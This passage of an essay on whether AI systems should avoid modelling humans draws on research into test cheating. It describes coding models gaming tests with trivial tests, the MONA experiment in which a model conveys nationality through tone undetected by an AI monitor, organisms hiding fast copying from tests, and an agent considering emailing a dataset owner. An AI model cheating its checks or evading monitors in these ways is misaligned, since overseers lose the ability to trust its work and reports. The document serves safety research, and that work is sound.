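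A test suite is an explicit specification, and models cheat by exploiting what it leaves out. Keeping human models out would make developers depend more heavily on such specifications while removing the system's ability to fill in the gaps. This is the most serious difficulty that test cheating raises for the approach.

Some of the programming tasks that the Qwen team collected from real projects had instructions only a few words long, or referred to private discussions that the model couldn't see. Some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. A system that knew only programming would have no basis for deciding which of these details mattered to anyone.

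The team built an AI judge to remove bad tasks. In its best configuration, the judge achieved an F1 score of about 81% at deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Training on the filtered tasks improved a model's results on two coding benchmarks and left them about the same on a third. People could filter the tasks themselves, but this would be slow for the very large collections used in training.

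Developers would also lose what systems can learn from users' feedback. The Qwen team used an AI to label more than 535,000 exchanges between professional programmers and a coding assistant. Excluding each conversation's opening request, about 20% of the users' messages expressed dissatisfaction and 3.5% expressed approval. About a fifth of the complaints arose because the assistant misunderstood the request. Training on this feedback raised a model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. Keeping human models out would exclude most of this information, because it is about what people want.

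Some tasks require much less modelling of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a difficult problem that people can specify without describing themselves. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a system has little room to cheat, though a person can still state the wrong theorem. Kumar and Garrabrant were less sure how to turn success at such tasks into a good future for people. Human models are therefore easiest to avoid on the tasks whose wider usefulness is least clear.

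### What defenders could reply

A defender of avoiding human models could point out that Kumar and Garrabrant never said hazards require such models, and that they asked for research on preventing specification gaming. Thaman's changes to the test environment are a good example of that research. This answers the claim that test cheating refutes their essay, but avoiding human models would still mean giving up instructions and feedback.

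Defenders could also argue that a system with knowledge only of its subject will cheat more obviously. GenProg's deleted features are easy to recognise, and its code came without a persuasive explanation. The "backward compatibility" case shows how an explanation can make a bad change look reasonable.

An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) suggests how knowledge of human language can help a system conceal what it is doing. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten version alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary RL, the model conveyed nationality through its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and the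 AI monitor did not detect this.

A system probably couldn't do this without having learned how tone works. But the model may not have been trying to evade the monitor. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, it still left nationality out and used tone instead.

Other evidence counts against the idea that systems without a model of humans cheat openly. GenProg's failures were easy to see once somebody looked, but three years passed before Qi and colleagues showed that most of its reported repairs were wrong. Ofria's digital organisms hid their fast copying from his tests, although they had no model of him. A system can also be hard to check just because it is better at its subject than the people checking it. Farquhar and colleagues mention the Go program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move that experts first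 took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant.

The claim that systems without a model of humans cheat more visibly is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could do so by showing human reviewers cheats from a model trained on ordinary text and from a code-only model of similar ability, then measuring how many of each the reviewers catch.

The defenders' best reply is that a system that knows almost nothing about people would find it much harder to deceive or pressure them. The Hugging Face attacker that thought of emailing a dataset's owner could do so only because it knew that people have inboxes and sometimes grant requests. But the objection that stopped it also depended on knowledge of people. Removing human models would therefore remove some reasons for restraint as well as some opportunities for harm.

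### Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement

By 2021, when he discussed avoidance with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant thought the 2019 essay had left out the best reason for it. If researchers learn to inspect an AI's internal workings, they might be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. They would find it much harder to tell whether a system that is supposed to think about people is doing so honestly or planning to manipulate them. A rule against modelling people at all would therefore be easier for inspectors to enforce than a rule against planning to manipulate them.

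Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect when legitimate work looks similar to it, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He thought the amount a system models people depends mainly on its task, since physics requires much less knowledge of people than sales does. He favoured steering AI towards subjects such as physics and engineering, but he wouldn't have put resources into a research programme on avoiding human models.

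Much of the conversation was about whether people should give a system feedback only on its results or also on how it reached them. Feedback on the process reveals more about the people giving it, including how they think a problem should be broken down and which methods they find acceptable. Shah suggested that process feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, a number he said he had made up. In a sales system, which has to learn about people anyway, he thought the increase might be 1%.

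Shah still thought process feedback was probably worth having, because a system that learns only from results might reach them by methods nobody chose or understands. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolutionary process and accepted that it might be the larger of the two risks. But he considered the risks different in kind, and he wanted researchers to explore both approaches because he wasn't satisfied with either.

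Shah thought that a system only somewhat smarter than people would struggle to plan a betrayal if it knew little about them. But a vastly smarter one might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study people, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant saw avoiding human models as a possible way to get useful scientific work out of AI before anyone had to give a system human values, but he didn't want to rely on it forever.

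### Feedback on results or on the process

Research on test cheating since 2021 bears on this disagreement. A grader that reports only whether a program passed its tests gives a system very little information about people, so it suits an approach that avoids human models. This kind of feedback also encourages test cheating, because every method of passing earns the same reward.

Farquhar, Shah and colleagues tested an alternative on a coding task. A language model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first model could therefore make its program more likely to pass by writing correct but trivial tests.

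Suppose, using invented numbers, that trivial and thorough tests both earn 1.0 for validity, and that a program then earns 1.0 on the trivial tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary RL adds these rewards, so writing trivial tests is worth 2.0 and writing thorough tests 1.6. The researchers' method, MONA, trains each step only on that step's own reward, so writing either kind of test is worth 1.0 and the model gains nothing by making the tests trivial.

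In general, ordinary RL chooses an action *a* in situation *s* to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards,

while MONA maximises

*rᴵ*(*s*, *a*) + *rᴬ*(*s*, *a*),

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

The researchers trained ten models with each method. The models trained with ordinary RL learned to write trivial tests and earned high rewards, but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that RL would have something to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how it learned.

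MONA doesn't stop a model from special-casing the tests in the second step, because that cheat takes only one step. It can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first.

The overseer also has to judge actions by predicting their results, not by observing them. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces part of the work, describes a spectrum along which approval depends increasingly on results, until the method becomes ordinary RL.

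Kumar and Garrabrant, though, see a system trained to earn an overseer's approval as the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but note that it leaves an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising. Switching from feedback on results to feedback on the process can therefore encourage a system to exploit its judges instead of its tests.

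On coding tasks, developers can sometimes get the benefits of process feedback without much of this risk. The Qwen monitor penalises particular commands and connections, so the model gets feedback on its process but learns little about human psychology from it. This works because much of the cheating on code leaves a recognisable record. A list of forbidden commands would not be enough to judge whether a transit plan serves its passengers, because that would require far more knowledge of people.

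Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, and then either model them very well or not at all. Training a language model mainly on test results does neither, because pretraining has already given the model extensive knowledge of people, and a pass or fail teaches it almost nothing about how to use that knowledge.
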